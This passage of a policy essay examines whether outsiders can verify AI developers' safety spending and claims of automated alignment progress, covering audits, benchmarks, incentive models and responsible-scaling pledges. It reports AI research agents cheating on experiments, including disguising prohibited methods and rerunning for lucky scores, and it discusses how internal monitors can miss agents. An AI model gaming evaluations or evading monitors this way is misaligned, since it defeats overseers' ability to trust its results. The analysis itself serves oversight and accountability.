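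Team closures seem to be better evidence of safety effort, because a company has little reason to fake one. Tech Brew reports that OpenAI has closed most of its safety teams. But reassigned researchers may continue the same work under another name, and OpenAI lists several current teams and projects in alignment, interpretability and the control of AI systems. A team can also formally remain open after losing its resources. The superalignment team existed for ten months while its leaders were asking for chips. A closure is therefore the strongest evidence when the researchers also leave the company, as Leike and Sutskever did.

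Analysts can also estimate a company's total computing power from chip sales, the size of its data centers and their electricity supply. With reports of its spending, they can make a rougher guess at how much goes to research. These estimates don't show how much goes to safety, because a data center uses about the same power whether its chips are making a model more capable or testing it for deception. But if a company declares what percentage it devotes to safety, the estimates let analysts convert that percentage into an approximate amount.

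### The Future of Life Institute's index

The most thorough outside comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the summer edition, seven experts graded nine companies on evidence collected up to 3 June. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

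None of the 37 indicators behind these grades measures how much a company spends on safety, so the grades don't rank companies by safety investment. The closest ones cover whether a company publishes safety research and supports outside researchers. Others cover matters such as whistleblowing policies, testing before release and watermarks. One records whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, which a company could do without spending anything on safety.

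The institute also sent each company a survey. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered it. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral did not, nor, for the first time, did xAI. In one question, the institute asked for the name and purpose of each technical safety team and the approximate number of full-time technical staff. Only Z.ai gave a number, "10+", for a team that works on immediate product safety. OpenAI listed areas of work and the two people who lead them. Anthropic gave links to its teams' websites, and Meta named its teams.

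None of the questions on safety practices and teams covers how much money or computing power a company devotes to safety. The largest sum in the answers comes from a separate organization, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which OpenAI said had committed $25 billion to curing disease and making society more resilient to AI. The foundation planned to invest at least $1 billion of this within a year, some of it in safety research and independent testing. That may do a lot of good, but it doesn't show how OpenAI divides its own chips between safety and new models.

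The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies tell it, and that it has difficulty distinguishing companies with poor safety practices from those that disclose little. Its grades may therefore be too low for secretive companies and too high for companies that describe their work well. The index is best read as a record of what companies can show the public, which is still useful. The experts' criticism of several companies for weakening their pledges to pause, for example, rests on public documents.

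### A developer's own figure

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research during a sample week in July went to safety, according to Soni in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. For research carried out by AI systems themselves, the share was 12%. Anthropic called these figures conservative because it had counted research as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally.

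Anthropic's figure is much more useful than OpenAI's pledge because it measures something that has already happened, and Anthropic gives the period and base and explains how it treated some of the hard cases. Anthropic also admits that computing power is an imperfect measure, since some safety research depends more on people (Business Today, *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*).

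But one week is a short sample. If a team uses 2 units of computing power in each of three weeks and 10 in the fourth, it averages 4 a week, and the company could truthfully report a week of 2 or a week of 10. There is no evidence that Anthropic picked a flattering week, but outsiders can't rule it out. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it will have outside evaluators work inside the company and monitor figures like these. Until they report, outsiders have only Anthropic's word for the 6%.

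Journalists soon changed what the number meant. In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary reported that between 6% and 12% of Anthropic's computing resources went to "safety monitoring". Safety monitoring is narrower than safety research, and a company's computing resources include the chips that serve its customers as well as those it uses for research. A reader of that article would think Anthropic was devoting more computing power to a narrower activity.

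In August 2026, OpenAI said that a new system for monitoring its riskiest work added about 20% to the computing power used by the work it covered, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. If that work used 30 out of 100 units of computing power, the monitoring would need another 6. This figure is separate from the 20% from 2023 and doesn't measure how much alignment research the company does.

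### What counts as safety?

A developer that uses 100 units of computing power might devote two to alignment research, five to safeguards in its products, such as filters that block requests for help with weapons, and four to security against theft of its models. It could truthfully say that it devotes 2% of its computing power to safety if it counts only alignment research, 7% if it adds the safeguards, 6% if it adds security instead, or 11% if it counts all three.

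The percentage also depends on the base. If the developer uses 40 of its 100 units for research and the other 60 to serve customers, its alignment work is 2% of the total but 5% of research. So a company that announced a safety share of 2% one year and 11% the next might have changed only the definition.

All three kinds of work matter, but a developer has commercial reasons to pay for safeguards and security. It is most likely to neglect alignment research, because that research mostly protects people who pay it nothing. A single figure of 11% would not show how little alignment research this developer does.

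Some work counts as both safety and product development. In 2023 OpenAI described reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgments of a model's answers guide its training, as a current technique for aligning AI. The technique also makes chatbots pleasant and useful enough to sell. If our developer spent ten units on it and counted that as safety too, its safety share would reach 21%.

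Anthropic counts work that advances safety and capability equally as capability work. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a stricter rule that counts anything that makes AI more capable as capability work, even if it also improves safety. Research that is three-quarters about safety and a quarter about capability would then drop out of the safety share. They concede that they can't define the boundary crisply and that there are many edge cases. An auditor could work with either rule, but could not compare the safety shares of two companies that used different ones.

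### Rewarding what can be measured

Even a perfectly clear measure can do harm if it covers only part of the job. A garage that pays its mechanics for each completed repair will get more repairs, but the mechanics may stop checking whether the bolts are tight. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analyzed this problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). When an agent has several tasks and the principal can measure only some of them, rewarding the measured tasks tends to draw effort away from the others, so the best reward may be a weak one or none.

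Suppose a developer has two safety tasks. It can improve its models' scores on published safety tests, which the government can measure, or look for dangers that nobody has thought to test for, which the government can't. Let a be its effort on the first task and b its effort on the second. The developer cares enough about safety to value each unit of either at 6, and the government pays it an extra r for each unit of a. The developer chooses a and b to make this as large as possible:

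6(a + b) + ra − ½a² − ½b² − ½ab

The last three terms are the cost of the effort. The final one is there because both tasks use the same people and chips, so more work on one makes the other more expensive. The developer's best choice is

a = 4 + (4/3)r and b = 4 − (2/3)r

Every increase in the reward therefore raises measured effort and lowers unmeasured effort. Suppose also that each task is useless without the other, so the public's protection is a multiplied by b.

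| Reward r | Measured effort a | Unmeasured effort b | Total effort | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 6 | 3 | 9 | 18 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 10 | 16 |
| 6 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 0 |

A small reward helps, but doubling it cancels the gain, and a large one leaves the public with no protection. Test scores and total effort rise as the reward grows, so a government that looked only at those measures would think its policy was working.

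In this example the tasks compete only partly. If every hour spent on one task were taken from the other, any reward for a, however small, would reduce b to zero. The government would then do best to offer no reward and rely on the developer's own concern for safety. If work on test scores also made it easier to discover new dangers, a strong reward would not reduce b. The result also depends on the developer doing some unmeasured work unprompted. If it does none, the government loses nothing by rewarding what it can see.

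Holmström and Milgrom pointed out that a principal can also get more of an unmeasured task by weakening the rewards for competing tasks. A developer's safety research competes with its work on more capable models, which brings in customers and investors. Limiting that work would make safety research relatively more attractive without anyone having to measure the quality of the research.

### Should there be a minimum share?

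In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least one third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed minimum shares of computing power for customers and for transparent safety research, as Gan (2026) notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*.

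A third is several times what Anthropic reported, so such a rule could change a lot. It would also bind a cautious developer's rivals, at least those it covered.

Gan models how a developer might divide its computing power among customers, safety research and research that makes its systems more capable. If AI development at full speed carried a 75% chance of catastrophe, moving computing power from customers to safety research early on would reduce that chance to 51% in Gan's main scenario. If the chance were 25%, it would fall to 14%. Cutting capability research as well lowered the risk by no more than one further percentage point under the best such rule Gan tested.

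The benefit depends on doing the safety work early enough to use the results. A company could satisfy a pledge like OpenAI's by doing nearly all the work in the last year, but it would then lose much of the benefit. Gan also finds that committing to a fixed share before anyone knows how well safety research will work has little downside, unless the research also makes AI systems more capable. The model assumes that computing power assigned to safety is used for safety.

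When its effort is hidden, a developer would look for the easiest way to comply. Suppose the developer with 100 units had to show that a third of them went to safety. It could count the 11 units it already spends on alignment, safeguards and security, add the 10 for human feedback, and relabel 12 units of ordinary model testing as safety. That would bring the total to 33 without any new research. If the rule counted chip-hours, the developer could also meet it with its oldest chips, the kind the superalignment team reportedly received.

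Requiring developers to devote a minimum share of computing power to safety might lead even an honest company to do worse research. The rule rewards rerunning a familiar experiment a thousand times, which takes many chips and few people, over closely reading a model's answers for signs of deception, which takes skilled people but little computing power. A minimum share of the whole budget would be fairer to work that depends on people, but companies could more easily inflate it with salaries and overheads.

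These objections apply most strongly to a high minimum with a loose definition. A modest minimum, limited to alignment research and based on records an auditor can check, would leave developers less room for relabeling and less reason to run pointless experiments to fill a quota. Such a minimum resembles the small reward in the table. Developers could probably meet a minimum of one third only if the definition were broad, and the public would then learn little from it about the work most at risk of neglect.

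Dean and Larsen would limit capability research directly. In their illustration, it falls from 66% of a company's computing power to 20%, and the share that serves customers rises to 51%. The auditor would only need to establish that the rest was not making AI more capable, which is easier than judging whether it was useful for safety. But a company would still be tempted to mislabel capability research, and it could use all the freed computing power to serve customers.

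### Safety tests that mostly measure capability

Governments could reward results instead of spending, for example by requiring good scores on safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues checked whether such benchmarks measured anything distinct from general ability. They combined models' results on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score, then measured how closely safety scores correlated with it.

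Scores on many safety benchmarks closely followed models' general capability. A popular test of truthfulness, for instance, largely measured how capable a model was. If the correlation between a safety benchmark and capability is 0.9, capability alone accounts for 81% of the variation in safety scores. A developer could then do no safety work, release a more capable model and announce progress on safety. Ren and colleagues called this safetywashing. Rewarding such scores would also give the company an incentive to do more of the work that makes its systems dangerous.

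Their finding did not apply to every benchmark. Some measures of bias and of willingness to behave unethically in pursuit of a goal were much less correlated with capability. On a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models scored as less safe because they knew more. Ren and several of the same colleagues later built MASK (2025), which tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs when pressured to lie. More capable models were more accurate but not more honest.

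The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index uses benchmarks, including tests of honesty under pressure, from the Center for AI Safety, where much of this research took place. It also uses older benchmark collections. The institute says good scores should be treated as a minimum, not a full picture of safety. Its reviewers credited Alibaba Cloud with better benchmark results than they had expected, although the company has published no safety framework. Better benchmarks make it harder to pass off capability as safety, but a developer can still train its models for a test once it knows what is in it.

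### The records an auditor would need

To confirm what share of its computing power a company used for safety, an auditor has to establish both the total and the amount that went to safety. For the total, the auditor needs a list of every chip the company owns or rents, including those at outside suppliers, because the company could move capability research to chips it did not declare. The auditor also needs conversion rates between types of chip. An hour on an old chip does less work than an hour on a new one, so a company that counted them equally could make its safety share look larger by running safety work on old chips.

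Dean and Larsen would have the company log who ran each piece of research, when, on which type of chip and for how many hours, along with the code and data. The logs would also show which AI agent started the job and what further jobs that job started. Without these links, a job labeled as safety could launch capability research that appeared nowhere in the accounts. For work that serves customers, the logs would show whether the company later used the results for training. Idle chips need their own category, or the company could count them as safety or capability research, whichever suited it.

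The company would then sort the work into categories and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with its method and an estimate of its errors. It would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that it had classified as not advancing capability, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. The sample would include at least one mislabeled project about 96% of the time if a tenth of the computing power in this category were really going to capability research, but only 45% of the time if the share were 2%. The auditor would still have to recognize a mislabeled project from its description, which takes someone who understands the research and can read the code.

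Dean and Larsen do not think their basic method could withstand a company determined to cheat. With further safeguards, they believe they could keep the error to about 6%, which might be good enough to verify a large cut in capability research. But if the 6% is a share of all computing power, it exceeds the 4% that goes to research without capability benefits in their example of a present-day company. An auditor could then confirm that the company had slowed down but could not tell whether it did any alignment research.

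Computing logs also leave out staff and money, so the auditor would need payroll records, a list of who works on what, and the budgets managers approved. The auditor would also need records of refused requests, which show what safety researchers wanted to do but could not. To check OpenAI's pledge, an auditor would need the contracts in force on 5 July 2023, the quarterly budgets since then, the requests OpenAI's leaders turned down, and a written statement of what the 20% was meant to cover.

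## Can outsiders tell whether automated alignment is making progress?

Complete records of chips, staff and budgets would show how much alignment research a developer had paid for, but not whether the research worked. Outsiders may soon find its results even harder to judge, because OpenAI and Anthropic want AI systems to do much of the research. Both companies announced progress in 2026. Before believing such an announcement, an outsider should find out who chose the milestone, who measured it, and whether it concerned alignment or AI research in general.

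### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025 Sam Altman set OpenAI a deadline of September 2026 for an AI assistant that could do research at the level of an intern, and March 2028 for a stronger AI researcher, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, that it had met the first deadline. It defined a research intern as an AI system that people direct and that can complete clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days.

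OpenAI chose, defined and measured this milestone itself. To its credit, it named the date eleven months ahead. It also doesn't seem to have made the goal easier at the last minute, because *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) had already described the goal in March as handling tasks that take a person a few days.

Much of OpenAI's evidence measures how heavily its staff use AI, rather than what they achieve with it. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and AI agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every day of human work.

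OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether the AI agents succeeded, and success rates generally rose between January and July. But OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. And in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had to step in at least once. OpenAI did not say what success rate on longer tasks would have met its goal. Without such a threshold, a company can decide after seeing its results that they are good enough.

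The milestone concerned AI research in general. OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher can also do alignment research, but its figures don't separate alignment from other work. Leaving out uncertain outcomes probably also removes much of the most important alignment work. An engineer can run a program to see whether it works, but nobody yet has a way to tell if a training method would keep a much more capable system honest.

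Some of what OpenAI published is easier to believe because it went against the company's interests. OpenAI admitted that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, safely. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called at the same time for AI companies to slow down and for mandatory safety rules, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. OpenAI wants the automated researcher it plans for March 2028 to advance alignment as well as AI capabilities, but the announcement included no test of whether the system had done so.

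### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic reported in September that its Claude model led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that this figure is based on a scale from 0, for work done without AI, to 5, for work AI does with nobody involved. At level 4 the AI "leads", meaning it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. None of the work reached level 5.

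Epoch AI, a research institute, designed the scale, so Anthropic did not define the levels to suit itself, but Anthropic did the measuring. It drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents and sorted them into 542 categories, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude then investigated how the company carried out these tasks, and a separate instance of Claude rated how automated they were. If Claude tends to overrate its own contribution, the second instance may well repeat the first one's mistake.

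Small changes in the rating could also move the index a lot. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, so at least 64% was at level 3, where AI does large parts of a task under close direction. If a more generous rater had moved a quarter of the level 3 work to level 4, the index would have been 42%. Campbell (2026) notes in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Anthropic believes other developers could reproduce the index and third parties could validate it. An outside reviewer could begin by rating a random sample of the tasks from the original records.

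In November, outsiders at METR checked a related claim using about 11 weeks of internal data and interviews with staff (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers believed that help from AI explained much of the change, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. The estimate is uncertain, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

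The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had called an earlier Anthropic report on self-improvement a "bait and switch", arguing that the company had shown faster coding under human direction rather than a system improving itself, Tom's Hardware reported. METR's finding partly addresses this criticism, because it is outside evidence that the models themselves are improving faster. But people still direct the work, and METR concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

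Anthropic's index covers AI research in general, and METR's estimate covers what the models can do. Neither shows whether alignment research has sped up. If it hasn't, faster progress in capabilities gives alignment researchers less time.

### Ten alignment failures

Anthropic's most direct claims about automated alignment come from experiments. In March, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) introduced *A3*, an AI agent that retrains models to reduce failures such as political bias. In April, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) described AI agents looking for ways to train a strong model under a weaker model's supervision. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the agents recovered 97% of the performance that weak supervision would otherwise lose, while two human researchers recovered 23%.

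The largest experiment followed in August. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents try to fix ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards).

For each failure, five AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method and wrote it up before it had any results. If a monitor approved the code, the agent trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program then scored the model on three to five public benchmarks. The agent used the score to plan its next attempt but never saw the test questions. The program also rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at math, general knowledge or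 following instructions.

A method's score was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. A method that raised a model from 40% to 70% would have closed half the gap. The AI agents closed between 26% and 96% of it, depending on the failure. Their best methods also worked on a benchmark they had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They mostly held up in Petri, a tool that tests how models behave in simulated conversations.

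Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas, and the AI agents' best methods beat all the researchers' ideas. According to Anthropic's summary, the AI agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while six human researchers averaged 20%. But the AI agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal.

Even that comparison gives the AI agents an advantage. The humans had up to eight hours to devise a method and could not test and revise it. The AI agents tried roughly 150 methods for each failure, and the study reported the best. If all 150 methods were equally good and chance typically moved each score by 3 points in either direction, the top score would be about 8 points too high. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and treat the result as evidence that AI agents can find many promising methods for people to refine, not as a direct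 comparison.

In a further test, a weaker system had to align a stronger one, which is closer to the situation that worries alignment researchers. Claude Sonnet 5 had to fix all ten failures in an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours it had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is impressive, but Sonnet 5 was working to improve the model's Petri score, which was also used to measure the final result. In the main experiment, nobody had used Petri to choose the methods.

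These results concern alignment, and Anthropic has published the software behind them, so outsiders can repeat the experiment. But the researchers chose failures that already had public benchmarks, and models that had plenty of room to improve on those benchmarks. The results are therefore mainly evidence about problems that researchers can already measure.

### Two rejected papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested how AI agents do research when there is no score to improve. For each of two unpublished papers, they gave agents the central question, six days, $3,000 of AI usage and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed the results as if for a leading conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them, a topic close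 to alignment. The other was about detecting when data has changed in ways that make a model unreliable.

The authors rejected both of the AI agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, and their initial ideas resembled the authors' own. But the agents dropped those ideas after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data, and presented the failures as findings. When AI reviewers criticized the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of rethinking the research. They also left more than half of their AI budget unspent.

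The main runs used Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that outscored 28 safety researchers in the Anthropic study. The difference in results is probably due to the task. When methods can be scored reliably, an AI agent can try 150 of them and keep the best. In open-ended research, it has to decide which experiment would settle the question and when to abandon an idea.

Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers, and the reviewers knew that AI had written what they were reading. Members of the core team also disclose that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. A run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures, so the problem was not limited to one model. But AI companies have released stronger models since, and Anthropic had deliberately limited its strongest model's ability to do this kind of research. The study is therefore good evidence about mid-2026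 systems but much weaker evidence about later ones.

### Why success is hard to recognize

A benchmark can cover only the failures its designers thought of. When Anthropic investigated cybersecurity incidents involving its models, it found that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the behavior, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution, but it could design that exercise only once it knew what to look for. An automated researcher that scored perfectly on the earlier tests might have done nothing about the problem.

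Flawed research can also look sound. A training method might remove the signs of deception that a test detects without removing the deception, and other researchers may not notice. Peer review is also inconsistent. In 2014 and 2021, the AI conference NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers. Kirgis and colleagues recount that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that a rerun would have reversed about half of the acceptances. A developer could submit hundreds of AI-written papers and announce only the accepted ones.

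The developer has the same difficulty monitoring its AI researchers as the public has monitoring the developer. In August, about 30,000 AI agents were working on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any given time. Raj reports that automated monitors flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of these reached a human. The monitors look for dangerous behavior, so they can miss an agent that reaches a false conclusion without doing anything dangerous.

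In the August study, a monitor confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, AI agents retrained the same model in the hope of a luckier score, but in some they disguised methods that the rules prohibited. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because the agents still tend to reveal it in their written reasoning, though later models may not. In separate experiments, Anthropic found that teams of agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than agents working alone, which matters because automated research will probably rely on teams.

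### Is checking easier than doing?

The case for automating alignment research rests largely on the claim that checking research is easier than producing it. OpenAI made this argument in *Our Approach to Alignment Research* (2022) and expected people to spend more and more of their time reviewing AI systems' work. Checking is also easier than producing in many other fields. For example, drivers who could never build a brake can still tell whether their car stops.

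Alignment may be different because the important test comes late. In *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025), John Wentworth warned that early powerful systems might produce alignment work that looks good to people who cannot tell that it is flawed. This can happen without any plotting by the AI, which only has to learn what its reviewers approve of. Chen and colleagues cite a similar argument by Bowkis and colleagues (2026) that automated researchers can be dangerous on tasks where flawed human judgment lets their errors through. Chen and colleagues consider their own tasks comparatively safe to automate because they can use a benchmark to test whether a fix works.

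Joe Carlsmith was more hopeful in *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025). He distinguished experimental work, which people can check fairly well, from conceptual work, on which even human experts often disagree. Developers could automate the experimental work first and use the results to get better at evaluating the conceptual work. The plan seems sensible, but it takes time, and a developer racing competitors may skip the second step.

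There is still little evidence on whether checking research is easier than doing it. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, both papers were bad, and the AI agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft. This suggests that AI systems may be better at judging research than at doing it, but a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as good. To find out, someone would have to give reviewers a mix of good and bad alignment research and see whether they could tell them apart.

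### Paying for reported progress

Economists have studied how to pay for research when only the researcher knows how it is going. *Breakthroughs, Deadlines, and Self-Reported Progress* (Brett Green and Curtis Taylor, 2016) models a project that needs two breakthroughs. The principal pays the running costs and can see when the project is complete, but only the agent knows whether the first breakthrough has happened. The agent can also neglect the work and spend the money for personal benefit.

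In their best contract, the principal guarantees funding until a soft deadline. If the agent then reports the first breakthrough, he gets a short final deadline to finish the project. He earns a reward only if he completes it.

The final deadline is short to discourage lying. Suppose each breakthrough takes an average of one year of steady work but can happen at any time. An agent who has made the first breakthrough has a 39% chance of finishing within six months. An agent who lied about it needs two breakthroughs in that time and has only a 9% chance. With a final deadline of two years, the chances would be 86% and 59%, so the deadline would discourage lying much less.

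If the agent has nothing to report at the soft deadline, the principal from then on terminates the project with the same probability each week until the agent reports progress. A fixed cut-off would tempt an agent without a breakthrough to claim one the day before, to gain a few more months. With random termination, an honest agent's prospects don't get worse as the weeks pass, so lying never becomes worthwhile. However, a good project may end through bad luck.

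The contract works only if the principal can recognize a finished project, and alignment may have no finished product that anyone can verify. A neglectful developer could report the first breakthrough, wait a few months and deliver a system that passes the developer's own tests, so the short deadline would not expose the neglect. The threat of termination would not work either, because ending a developer's alignment research while it kept building more capable systems would leave the public worse off. A government would instead have to threaten to stop the development of those systems, and allow it to continue only if they passed an independent test.

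Green and Taylor assume that the project will succeed if the agent works on it for long enough. Dirk Bergemann and Ulrich Hege do not make that assumption in *Venture Capital Financing, Moral Hazard, and Learning* (1998). In their model, an investor funds a project that may be hopeless, and the entrepreneur running it can secretly divert the money. If the project produces nothing, the investor cannot tell whether the idea was bad or the entrepreneur diverted the money.

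Suppose there is a 50% chance that a method of automated alignment can work, and that a year of diligent research on a workable method has a 40% chance of a breakthrough. After a year without one, an outsider who assumes the developer was diligent should lower the chance that the method can work to 37.5%. A developer that secretly did no research has no new evidence, so it still puts the chance at 50%. The public might therefore give up on a workable method that nobody had seriously tried.

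If the outsider also starts with even odds that the developer is diligent, a year without a breakthrough lowers both probabilities to 44%. She doubts both the method and the developer slightly more, but can't tell which is responsible for the lack of progress. Bergemann and Hege found that this kind of problem can make investors stop funding good projects too early. Public support for automated alignment could suffer in the same way if developers took funding and offered only excuses.

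### How much an announcement should change our minds

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer is diligent about automated alignment. A diligent developer would announce that it had reached its milestone 60% of the time. A neglectful developer writes its own test, so it would make the same announcement 50% of the time. If the developer announces the milestone, the probability that it is diligent is

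0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 55%

The announcement has barely changed anything. Now suppose an independent body writes and runs the test, and a neglectful developer passes only 10% of the time. The same announcement raises the probability to

0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 86%

An independent test makes a diligent developer's success more informative because a neglectful developer can rarely match it. It also makes a developer's silence more informative. The test does not make the diligent developer more likely to succeed.

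| Who writes the test? | Belief after an announcement | Belief after no announcement |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | 55% | 44% |
| An independent body | 86% | 31% |

A developer might try to make up for weak tests by announcing many milestones. It would need about ten announcements based on its own tests to be as convincing as one independent result, assuming each provided separate evidence. If ten benchmarks share a blind spot, together they may be little more convincing than one of them.

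A diligent developer should therefore want an independent test, because it can use the result to distinguish itself from neglectful rivals. But the 10% figure assumes that a neglectful developer can't see the questions beforehand or train its models to pass without fixing the underlying problem. It also assumes that the test measures alignment. METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving faster is independent, but it should hardly change anyone's opinion of the company's alignment research, because it doesn't measure alignment.

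### Waiting or neglecting?

A developer can have a good reason to do little alignment research today. Suppose it has $1 billion to spend and expects next year's AI systems to make each dollar of research five times as productive. If it waits, it expects to get research that would cost $5 billion today.

Waiting for better tools is a mistake if dangerous systems arrive before them or at the same time. That could easily happen, since a system good enough to do alignment research may also be good enough to speed up capability research. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment could improve more slowly than capability, because capability researchers get feedback more easily. Some failures may appear only after an AI agent has worked for days, so each test of a possible fix would be slow. Research whose steps must be done in order also cannot all be left until the last year.

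Outsiders also cannot tell from a developer's reports whether it is putting off alignment research because it plans to automate it or because it doesn't want to pay for it. In both cases, the developer can say that its tools are improving and that the main effort will come later. Outsiders have to look for actions that a developer planning to automate the research would take and one unwilling to pay for it would rather avoid.

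One is preparatory spending. A developer that expects to rely on automated researchers will need people who can judge their work, tests for failures that have no benchmark yet, and enough chips to run the research when the tools are ready. It cannot acquire all of this quickly. The computing power that OpenAI promised its superalignment team in 2023 was this kind of preparation, because the team aimed to build an automated alignment researcher. A serious developer might also repeat the experiment with unpublished papers every few months, using only alignment questions. It could easily afford each run, which would require $3,000 of AI usage, plus chips and several days of experts' time.

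A developer could also commit to dated tests, stating now what its automated researchers should be able to do by, say, next June, and letting an outside body hold the test questions and publish the result. Such a test is useful to a developer that is really waiting for these tools, because it needs to know whether they are on schedule, while a neglectful developer would prefer a vague goal that it can interpret later.

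Outsiders can learn the most from what a developer plans to do if automation fails. If it expects AI to solve alignment by 2028 and that doesn't happen, it could hire more human researchers, delay its next system or move computing power away from capability research. IFP, a think tank, has proposed a similar fallback for public policy. If automated AI research crossed a threshold of severe risk, policy would give companies incentives to shift resources from the risky work toward making it safer or toward using existing AI. A developer with no fallback is betting that automation will succeed, and the public would bear much of the loss if it failed.

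None of this evidence is perfect. A neglectful developer might spend a little on preparation for show. But it would have to give up a lot to prepare seriously, risk failing a public test and accept a delay if it failed.

### Who can move the milestone?

A fallback does little good if the developer can drop it when it becomes burdensome. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once committed the company to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped that pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

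The new policy relies on Risk Reports and on a Frontier Safety Roadmap, in which Anthropic sets goals for its own safety work. Anthropic also grades its own progress and can revise the goals. OpenAI had already given itself similar flexibility in 2025, when it said it might adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Anthropic's old pledge to pause was evidence of what it would do if its safety work fell behind. Whatever its reasons for withdrawing the pledge, outsiders lost that evidence when they were most likely to need it. According to The Next Web, Anthropic has said that a pause by one company would simply change who leads, and that it wants a verifiable way for several companies and countries to slow down together. This argument is serious because a promise to pause alone might have done little good, and there is also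 some merit in withdrawing a promise one no longer expects to keep. But a company that merely wanted to avoid pausing could have made the same revision and given the same explanation.

Anthropic also decides whether it has reached the thresholds in its policy. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom thezvi quotes, interpreted METR's findings and the policy to mean that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" as well.

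Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, promised a report on where the company stands relative to it, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but said it was hard to tell by how much. When even the developer is unsure, whether it has crossed a threshold can depend on how the threshold is worded. Outsiders can compare published versions of the policy to see when Anthropic changes that wording, but they cannot hold the company to the earlier version.

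## Do reporting duties and protected insiders narrow the gap?

A developer that writes its own milestones also decides what to tell outsiders about them. According to an old argument in economics, this need not matter much, because companies with good news will publish it and outsiders can assume the worst about companies that stay silent. If that worked for AI safety, governments would not need to require reporting.

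### Reading silence

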